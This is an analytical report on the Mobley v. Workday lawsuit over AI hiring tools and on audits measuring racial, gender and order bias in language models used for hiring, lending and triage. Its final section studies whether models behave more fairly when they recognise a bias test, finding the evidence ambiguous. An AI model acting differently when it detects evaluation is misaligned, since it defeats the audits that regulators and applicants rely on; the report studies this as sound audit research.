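Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One of the jobs had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

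Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, and the commission dismissed it in November 2022, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). He sued Workday in February 2023. Three other applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs.

The case now centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application. It grades the match from "strong" to "low", according to the May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and that applicants often cannot advance without getting past these tools. Mobley also described a tool that allegedly detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and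 then recommends fewer of them. That would resemble situation D, where a fine-tuned model learns from a lender's biased records.

Workday told the trade publication HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools consider only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. Mobley argues that software can infer such traits from other information. His CV shows that he graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college, in 1995, which suggests both his race and his age. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, found it plausible that Workday's tools could make that inference.

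### How a software supplier becomes an employer's agent

Workday argued that the employment laws do not cover software vendors. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* in July 2024. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so she decided only what would follow if Mobley could prove them.

The judge began with the definition of "employer", which in Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act includes "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held that an agent is directly liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and deciding whom to interview are such functions, since Title VII forbids employers to "refuse to hire" people because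 of their race. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated those functions to Workday's software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who reads CVs. She relied on a 1982 case in which an outside company ran a retirement plan and allegedly used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The appeals court had focused on what the employer delegated rather than how the company did the work. She reasoned that if software were exempt, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

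The judge contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, but the maker of the spreadsheet is not its agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the program merely applied it. An email provider is not an agent either just because its service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly go further by helping to determine who is suitable.

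This distinction makes the 1:50 a.m. rejection harder to interpret. Judge Lin accepted it as a sign of automation. But an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), suggested that the employer might have set a minimum qualification that Mobley lacked. If so, the rejection was automatic, but Workday's role was closer to that of the spreadsheet.

The judge also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She concluded that Congress had included agents in the definition to close such gaps.

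The theory is weakest on control. At common law, an agent normally acts under the control of the person it represents, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Judge Lin even treated the lack of tight control as a reason to hold the supplier liable, because suing only the employers might not be enough. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) tries to resolve this with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law. Under the Restatement, an employer needs only the right to control its agent, even if it seldom uses that right. Workday's customers meet this definition because they can switch off features, overrule results or end the contract. But an employer has similar powers over a spreadsheet, so control cannot distinguish Workday from a neutral tool, and the theory depends on how much of the decision the software makes.

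### How little foresight matters under this theory

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but under binding precedent, knowing about such effects does not amount to intending them. The disparate-impact claims, which require no proof of intent, survived. Foreseeing a disparity therefore does not by itself make a supplier liable for disparate treatment, and a supplier can be liable for disparate impact even if it never thought to look for one.

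Knowledge did matter for Mobley's claim that Workday aided its customers' discrimination, because California law requires the helper to know that the employer is breaking the law. The judge dismissed this claim because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination. Such a claim would be even harder to make against the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know which employers use it.

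Mobley's evidence of a disparity was weak. Judge Lin compared his rejections to those of more than 100 qualified applicants like him who all failed to get jobs with one employer. The comparison was generous, because one man's applications share more than his race, age and disability, and something else they share could explain the rejections. His evidence was enough to let the case proceed, but at trial the plaintiffs will need data on how the tools treat whole groups.

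Some of the most useful data, the results of Workday's own bias tests, may stay secret. The plaintiffs asked for them, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it. Workday meanwhile tells the press that its rigorous tests confirm its tools do not harm protected groups. The benefit of such a ruling is that a developer that fears lawsuits can test for bias through its lawyers without creating evidence against itself. But it also lets the developer cite its testing in public while withholding the data from the people who say its product harmed them.

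### The dispute over suing as a group

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. The judge replied that the members shared the same injury of losing the chance to compete on equal terms. When Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

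Workday told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period in question, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Chang describes the same figure as the number of applications processed. Either way, the figure counts applications, not people, and does not show how many the AI features scored.

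In July 2025 the judge added Spotlight and Fetch, which came from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday said HiredScore used entirely separate technology. The judge postponed deciding whether different scoring algorithms should split the group.

That question is now due for an answer. The plaintiffs also want to bring a class action, with a hearing in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

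- For most of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The court has not ruled on any of this. If the last point is accurate, it suggests that a rejection through Workday's platform is poor evidence that its AI was involved. It does not show that the features are harmless, because most job applications fail anyway.

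Workday also argues that the court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Chang's account of agency gives this argument some support. Chang considers the supplier an agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. Workday could therefore be an agent of one employer and not of another that uses identical software, and a supplier that does not know how recruiters use its scores cannot be sure whether it is an agent.

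### The California ruling of June 2026

In March 2026 Judge Lin ruled on a new version of the complaint. The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs then added facts linking Workday's conduct to California so that they could sue under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

On 22 June the judge let those claims proceed, even for applicants who live outside California. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters and that the screening took place there. The judge also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal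 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The ruling could matter to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also have their headquarters in California, but an applicant would first have to show that the developer was acting for the employer.

The judge dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either. Neither decision concerned whether the software discriminates.

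### Whether the theory reaches general-purpose models

No court appears to have decided whether the maker of a general-purpose model can be an employer's agent, and Judge Lin's reasoning could support either answer. A language model that chooses the ten best candidates does much more than a spreadsheet, but her test also requires the employer to have delegated a hiring function to the supplier.

The employer's instructions also affect whether a developer looks like a toolmaker or an agent, so the same developer could look different from one conversation to the next. A chatbot told to "reject anyone without a nursing licence" applies the employer's own rule, much as a spreadsheet would. If the employer instead tells it to "pick the best ten", the model has to work out what makes a good nurse.

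The closest case Chang discusses to situation A, where an employer pastes CVs into a chatbot, is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation suit that OpenAI won. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and realised within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. Chang reasons that the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the output. That comparison does not fit a recruiter who pastes in 300 CVs and interviews the top ten without reading the rest, because by Chang's own standard for recommendation tools, that recruiter has handed over the decision.

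A better defence for the chatbot's developer is that it never agreed to act for the employer. Terms that prohibit using the chatbot for hiring decisions would help prove this. But the defence could fail, because under the *Restatement* a company can show agreement by performing the requested service, and the chatbot did produce the ranking.

In situation B, the integrator that sells a CV screener is in much the same position as Workday. The developer of the underlying model is one step further from the employer and may have no contract with any employer. An applicant would have to argue that the employer delegated the screening to the integrator, which then delegated it to the developer. Judge Lin's focus on function leaves room for that argument, but every decision she relied on involved an employer that had delegated work directly to another company.

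A developer in situation C that markets its model for hiring and contracts with employers could easily be an agent if the model ranks or rejects applicants. If the developer contracts with a lender instead, a rejected borrower would have to rely on the definitions in credit law, because the ruling interprets the word "agent" in employment laws.

Chang does address situation D, concluding that a company that publishes open weights is not the agent of an employer that downloads them, because the employer has not delegated anything to it by contract. This is convincing for a general-purpose model. It would be less convincing for a company that sold employers a CV-ranking model to run on their own machines, since Judge Lin did not think that selling a program should let a supplier escape liability.

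Chang also argues that this kind of liability would not cripple the software industry, because staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades. The comparison suits Workday, which sells a hiring product. It fits developers of general-purpose models less well, because they usually don't know the vacancy or the applicants, as a staffing agency does.

### What remains of disparate impact

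With the intent claims gone, Mobley's federal case depends entirely on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directs federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Private lawsuits like this one can continue because Title VII explicitly covers disparate impact. But applicants have lost the support of the EEOC, which had filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024 and removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025.

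Losing the guidance matters less for the agency theory than it may seem. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and Workday has used that decision against the age claim. Chang replies that Judge Lin's reading of "agent" does not depend on the EEOC's views because she based it on the statutes and earlier court decisions, and Lin's order supports this.

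The age claim, which 15,000 people have joined, could fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the claim. The race claim is stronger, unless the courts accept the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower view of disparate impact.

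Regulation B, the federal credit rule, no longer recognises disparate impact, so a developer faces less risk from federal regulators if its model assesses borrowers than if it screens job applicants.

Some states have moved the other way. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts the federal order with new measures in New York and New Jersey. California's employment regulations of October 2025 directly address the question in *Mobley* by defining an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to perform a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system. The word "indirectly" could help an applicant in situation B bring a claim against the developer behind the integrator, but only if the developer acted on the employer's behalf.

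These regulations, Judge Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' latest complaint agree on the theory, but they are hardly the three independent sources that Chang calls them. The regulations and the complaint both came after Lin's 2024 order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had strong reason to copy her wording. The regulations still matter because they give California applicants a written rule to rely on, whatever happens to the federal case.

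In January 2026 a group of other applicants avoided the dispute over discrimination law by suing Eightfold, another hiring-software company, under federal and Californian laws on consumer reports. Those laws were written for businesses such as credit bureaus and background checkers, and they do not require the applicants to prove that the software treated any group worse than another. Chang thinks the applicants' lawyers chose this route partly because Eightfold only recommends candidates to recruiters, which would make it harder to call the company an agent.

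## Hiring audits that found the direction of bias changing between models

Researchers can test a language model for discrimination without waiting for a lawsuit like *Mobley*, by sending it as many invented job applications as they like. An audit from June 2026 found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured applicants with White-sounding names, as human recruiters do. Newer models from several developers either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names. A developer that had tested only the older model would have wrongly predicted which applicants its next one would disadvantage.

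### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of candidates

Gao and colleagues copied the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large US employers, but sent the applications to fourteen language models. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate separately.

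The researchers then compared men's and women's names in the same way, with 48,048 pairs and thirteen of the models. The table shows which group got more "yes" answers, and by how many percentage points:

| Developer | Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| OpenAI | GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
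| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Meta | Llama-3.3-70B | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| Google | Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
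| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| xAI | Grok-4.1-fast | Black, 0.40 | Not tested |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model here from 2023 and the only one that clearly favoured White-sounding names or men. The smallest gaps are weak evidence, because with fourteen models tested there is a good chance of finding at least one gap by luck. After a correction for this, the racial gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast and the gender gap for Gemma-4-31B are no longer significant.

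### How McNemar's test works

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the race pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' totals, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a split as uneven as 953 to 443 could easily be chance. If the race that a name suggests made no difference, each of these 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With *b* for the pairs that favoured the White-sounding name and *c* for those that favoured the Black-sounding one, the statistic is

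χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The subtracted 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 10.83 about once in a thousand, so it is not a believable explanation for 185.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true when four of them share an advertisement, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a check that treated each advertisement as one unit.

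The statistic depends on how unevenly the disagreements split between the two groups, so a model can pass even if names often change its answers. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named one in 904, which gives a statistic of about 0.6. Its answers differed in 1,775 pairs in total, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. Some of those differences may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to prevent it. The rest would mean that particular names help or hurt particular applicants without producing an overall racial gap.

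Gao and colleagues describe the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own estimate of the human gap was 2.1 points, about the same as the model's. In proportion, the model's gap is much smaller, because the model accepted 91% of candidates while the employers contacted only about a quarter. The model accepted Black-named candidates at about 98% of the rate for White-named candidates. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25% of candidates in the gender test, so its gap of 5.8 points put men's rate at about 79% of women's, just under the four-fifths threshold.

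### Whether newer training reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from huge amounts of text. On their account, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White-sounding names from its training text, later post-training pushed models too far the other way, and better methods are now bringing them back towards neutrality.

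This is a hypothesis, because the audit did not compare any model before and after post-training. A developer could easily run that comparison, since it has both versions. The evidence for a return to neutrality also comes mainly from OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names.

The evidence about older models is even thinner, because it comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, and other researchers have got different results for GPT-3.5. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a paper on hiring in Japan, reviews an earlier test called JobFair. Seven of the ten models in that test were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 showed significant gender bias in every industry. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5,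 one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither.

Differences in test design probably explain some of this disagreement, but not the contrast within Gao and colleagues' audit, where every model got the same prompt and the same kind of candidates. The contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors is therefore reliable for that prompt, but it is doubtful whether 2023 models in general favoured White applicants and men.

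Gao and colleagues used a single prompt, which is a serious limitation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement could determine whether non-White candidates gained or lost. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on, and signalled race only through names. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues found across 14.8 million prompts that both the size and the direction of a measured bias can depend on which cue is used to signal a group.

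### Women preferred for the job, men offered more money

An audit of interview decisions alone can also miss a bias in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) used 120 real, anonymous résumés from 24 fields. They gave each résumé a series of men's and women's names, or gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked the model how qualified the candidate was, whether it would hire them and how much it would pay.

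Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models usually rated them as better qualified. Most of the models, with the exceptions of GPT-4 and Gemini, still offered women less money, but the gap was small, averaging under three cents in the dollar across all industries. A version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was among the models that strongly favored hiring women. This is further evidence that the preference did not begin with the newer models.

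Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap on a larger scale. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The male versions averaged higher salaries than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

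Racial differences varied from model to model, as in Gao and colleagues' audit, but they are harder to interpret here. When Keita and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise the groups, the models identified the White versions as intended only 8% of the time.

On gender, the two audits seem to contradict each other about GPT-4o-mini. It favoured women by 1.85 points for interviews, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated $899 more for the male version of a résumé. However, Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in titles, pronouns and descriptive words as well as names. For example, a woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical".

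To separate these causes, the researchers swapped the descriptive words and the identity details independently on 300 of the résumés. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male-coded words raised the salary by about 1%, while a man's name, title and pronouns had no significant effect. The male version's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from the words, which mostly resolves the contradiction.

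In the same role, the male identity details alone raised the salary by 1.2% to 1.5% for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. DeepSeek's models thus seem to favor women for interviews and men for pay, though the two audits may not have used the same version. In the senior role, the male details clearly raised the salary only for Llama.

Opposite biases do not cancel each other out. A man who is denied an interview gains nothing when another man gets a higher pay offer, and American law forbids sex discrimination in both decisions. If a developer tested only interview decisions, found a preference for women and trained the model to remove it, the pay gap could stay the same or widen.

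### General models against a specialised hiring model

All of these audits used matched résumés. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) instead compared selection rates among real applicants. It tested general-purpose models against Match Score, a product of the hiring-software company Eightfold, where all four authors worked. A group of applicants sued Eightfold in January 2026.

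The researchers took about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and removed names, addresses and other personal details from the résumés. Each model scored how well the candidate suited the job, and the researchers counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. They used candidates' self-reported race and gender to calculate the ratios for the four-fifths rule.

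They measured accuracy as the chance that a model would score a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Success meant reaching a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer. These are the results for Match Score and four of the nine general-purpose models:

| Model | Race ratio | Gender ratio | Race and gender combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
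| Match Score | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.809 | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.773 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.718 | 0.873 | 0.603 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini | 0.640 | 0.938 | 0.647 | 0.76 |

Of the nine general-purpose models, only DeepSeek R1 had a race ratio above 0.8, and all nine fell below 0.8 when the researchers combined race and gender. Match Score passed every check and was the most accurate.

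The authors' commercial interest and some features of the design are reasons to want an independent replication. Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data, while the general-purpose models got one prompt and no examples. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, it would also have influenced the outcomes used to test its predictions.

The race ratios compare the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates among seven, some of them probably small, which tends to exaggerate disparities. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American applicants with Asian ones and has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the true figure could be above 0.8. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of White ones, a ratio of 0.96.

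Anzenberg and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the disparities reflect bias inside the language models, because real applicants also differ in experience and skills. But if an independent test confirmed that Match Score, a specialised model, is more accurate and produces more equal selection rates, it might count in a disparate-impact case as an equally effective alternative with less impact.

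### Why a matched-résumé test and real selection rates can disagree

A matched-résumé test measures disparate treatment by checking whether the model's answer changes when only the candidate's name does. Selection rates, which compare how groups fare given their members' actual qualifications and career histories, measure disparate impact.

The two kinds of audit can give very different results for Eightfold's procedure. Any model would pass a name-swapping audit, apart from random variation, because the software deletes the names before the résumés reach the model, which makes the two résumés identical. Yet with those same deletions, eight of the nine general-purpose models had race ratios below 0.8. An integrator that hides names can therefore honestly report a perfect result on a name-swapping audit while its customers face disparate-impact claims.

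Conversely, selection rates can be equal even though a model treats individual men and women differently. This may happen if the women applying for a job have less experience on average and the model gives women's names a small bonus. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tested for this kind of cancellation using about 60,900 résumés generated from US population statistics. It estimated how much of each group difference came from education and experience, how much from names and addresses, and how much from neither. In 6 of 120 tests, effects in opposite directions left almost no overall gap.

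Their method could help a developer find out why a disparity exists, but it treats education as a legitimate reason for one. The education requirement in *Griggs* had little to do with the job, so a developer that does not know which job is being filled cannot safely make that assumption.

A developer can invent the candidates for a matched-résumé test. But to measure selection rates, it needs real applicants or a realistic substitute, and the result will apply only to that pool. Unless it has a contract with the customer, as in situation C, it may not know whose applications to ask for.

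### Predicting the next model from the last

A developer could not have learned much about its next model by auditing its last one. If OpenAI had run this audit on GPT-3.5-turbo, the results would have given the wrong direction of bias for GPT-4o-mini on both race and gender. GPT-4o-mini slightly favors Black-sounding names and women, but GPT-5.4-mini has neither preference. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku has a large gender gap and no clear racial gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 has a much smaller gender gap and a racial gap.

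The best simple forecast after 2024 would have been that the next model would either favour women and Black-sounding names or show no clear gap. That would have been right for every newer model in Gao and colleagues' audit. But the forecast doesn't include the size of the gap, which a developer needs in order to know whether it is trivial or large enough to fail the four-fifths check, as Claude 3 Haiku's was.

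*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found a similar result for investment decisions. Facchini repeatedly tested models from five developers over 13 months, having them decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Female founders had an advantage in all 16 runs, but its size changed. It was 0.19 standard deviations in a 2025 DeepSeek model and 0.54 in its replacement.

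A bias can also change form. The older DeepSeek model favored graduates of elite universities mainly by giving them larger investments, while its replacement did so mainly by funding them more often. Someone who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Even an audit of the current model can go out of date. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same named version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The overall pattern of results differed significantly, although no single effect passed the strictest test. It is unclear whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it ran.

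Since October 2026, Google has openly answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. An integrator that audited the older model could therefore be selling a product built on a model it has never tested. New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year, but none of the providers that Facchini studied promises a year's notice before retiring a model. The lender in situation D downloaded its model, so it avoids this problem until it fine-tunes the model again.

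Developers can make up for poor predictions cheaply by testing each new model before release. Anzenberg and colleagues paid roughly $10 per 1,000 assessments for most of the general-purpose models. At that price, the 48,048 assessments in Gao and colleagues' race test would cost about $500 per model, and probably less, since a one-word answer costs less than a reasoned score. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer would find it hard to justify skipping the test to avoid such a small burden.

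## Whether a developer's test predicts what happens in real use

The result of a $500 test may not hold when an employer writes its own prompt, and the test is worth the money only if it does. In 2025, researchers found that models with almost no racial bias in a simple hiring test showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company. A larger audit in 2026 found no clear racial or gender bias in five newer models, but its short prompts had no such details. In that audit, a candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as race or sex did, or more.

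### Five models in hiring, lending and medical triage

The 2026 audit grew out of an experiment on charitable aid. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave fourteen models fictional appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked several side by side. If models behaved the same way in hiring, a developer that tested its model by asking for ratings would wrongly predict how it treats applicants when an employer asks for a ranking.

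In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each field, they used twelve invented profiles and gave each one 40 different names, with each name signalling a sex and one of four racial groups. The models rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in sets of four.

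The researchers had planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and of women with men, across every field and format. After correction for the number of comparisons, none showed a significant difference. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications. The shortlisting rate for Black-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White-sounding ones, well within the margin of error.

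The reversal did not appear either. The models rated Black-named job candidates 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage that Lukk found. Taken alone, this difference would barely count as statistically significant, and four of the five models rated these candidates higher, so a small preference may be real. But when Vohra and Ravikiran reran two of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the difference in those two shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

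Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike many real ones. An employer with ten interview slots needs a strict order, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that forcing one may have caused part of the original reversal.

### How small a bias the audit could have missed

An audit may show no bias because there is none or because the method is too weak to detect it. To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 96% of the largest disparity and 76% of a disparity half that size. For one a fifth the size of the largest, the estimate was roughly right, but its margin of error included zero. The method can therefore detect larger disparities but can miss small ones.

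They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference as large as a limit chosen in advance. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data rule out a difference of zero. For rankings, the limit was 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in Lukk's experiment. A candidate with that penalty would drop one place about once in every fifteen rankings.

The first 150 sets of hiring applications were too few to rule out such a penalty, so the researchers ran 600 more. The estimated difference between Black-named and White-named candidates was then 0.008 positions, and the 90% interval stayed within 0.052 positions of zero. This was inside the limit, so they could rule out a penalty of the published size.

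The audit included no extra rankings for lending or triage. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

Even the hiring result is narrower than it sounds. The figure of 0.052 comes from comparing Black and White applicants, but the published ranking penalty fell on Asian claimants, not Black ones.

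### The order of the list

Candidates whom Vohra and Ravikiran listed first gained about 0.11 places on average, or one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The margin of error on the difference is wide, so it is not certain that position mattered more than race or sex.

A November 2026 audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb), found much stronger order effects in the opposite direction. It tested four open-weight models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India. The researchers made each résumé stronger or weaker by adding or removing specific qualifications, so they knew which of two candidates should win. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger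 candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. In sets of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

Because the direction of order effects varies, a developer cannot correct for them with a fixed bonus for later candidates. An integrator can shuffle the résumés, repeat the request and average the results. A recruiter in situation A, who pastes résumés into a chatbot, will probably submit them once, in whatever order the files are in. Order effects could become discriminatory if the order is related to a protected characteristic. For example, an alphabetical list may place some ethnic groups' surnames nearer the top.

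### Whether models act differently when they recognise a test

A model might treat groups equally only when it detects that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this using rankings of two kinds of profile sets. Transparent sets repeated one profile under four names that suggested different races. Disguised sets mixed stronger and weaker profiles so that no single request looked like a test of race. Across all the disguised sets, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality.

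In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. Answering in their own words, the models called 89% of the transparent sets fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When the researchers supplied a list of possible answers, the figures rose to 100% and 70%. However, the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of disguised sets in which every name suggested the same race and sex. The list seems to have prompted that answer, so the answers to the open question are more reliable.

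The models gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent set. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and a tie is the sensible answer for otherwise identical applications, so the ties need not mean that the models were hiding a preference. The models also called 89% of these sets fairness tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing the same application four times. Lukk's results are ambiguous in the same way. When the models divided $10,000 between claimants, the racial disparity was $121 in disguised sets and $36 in transparent ones.

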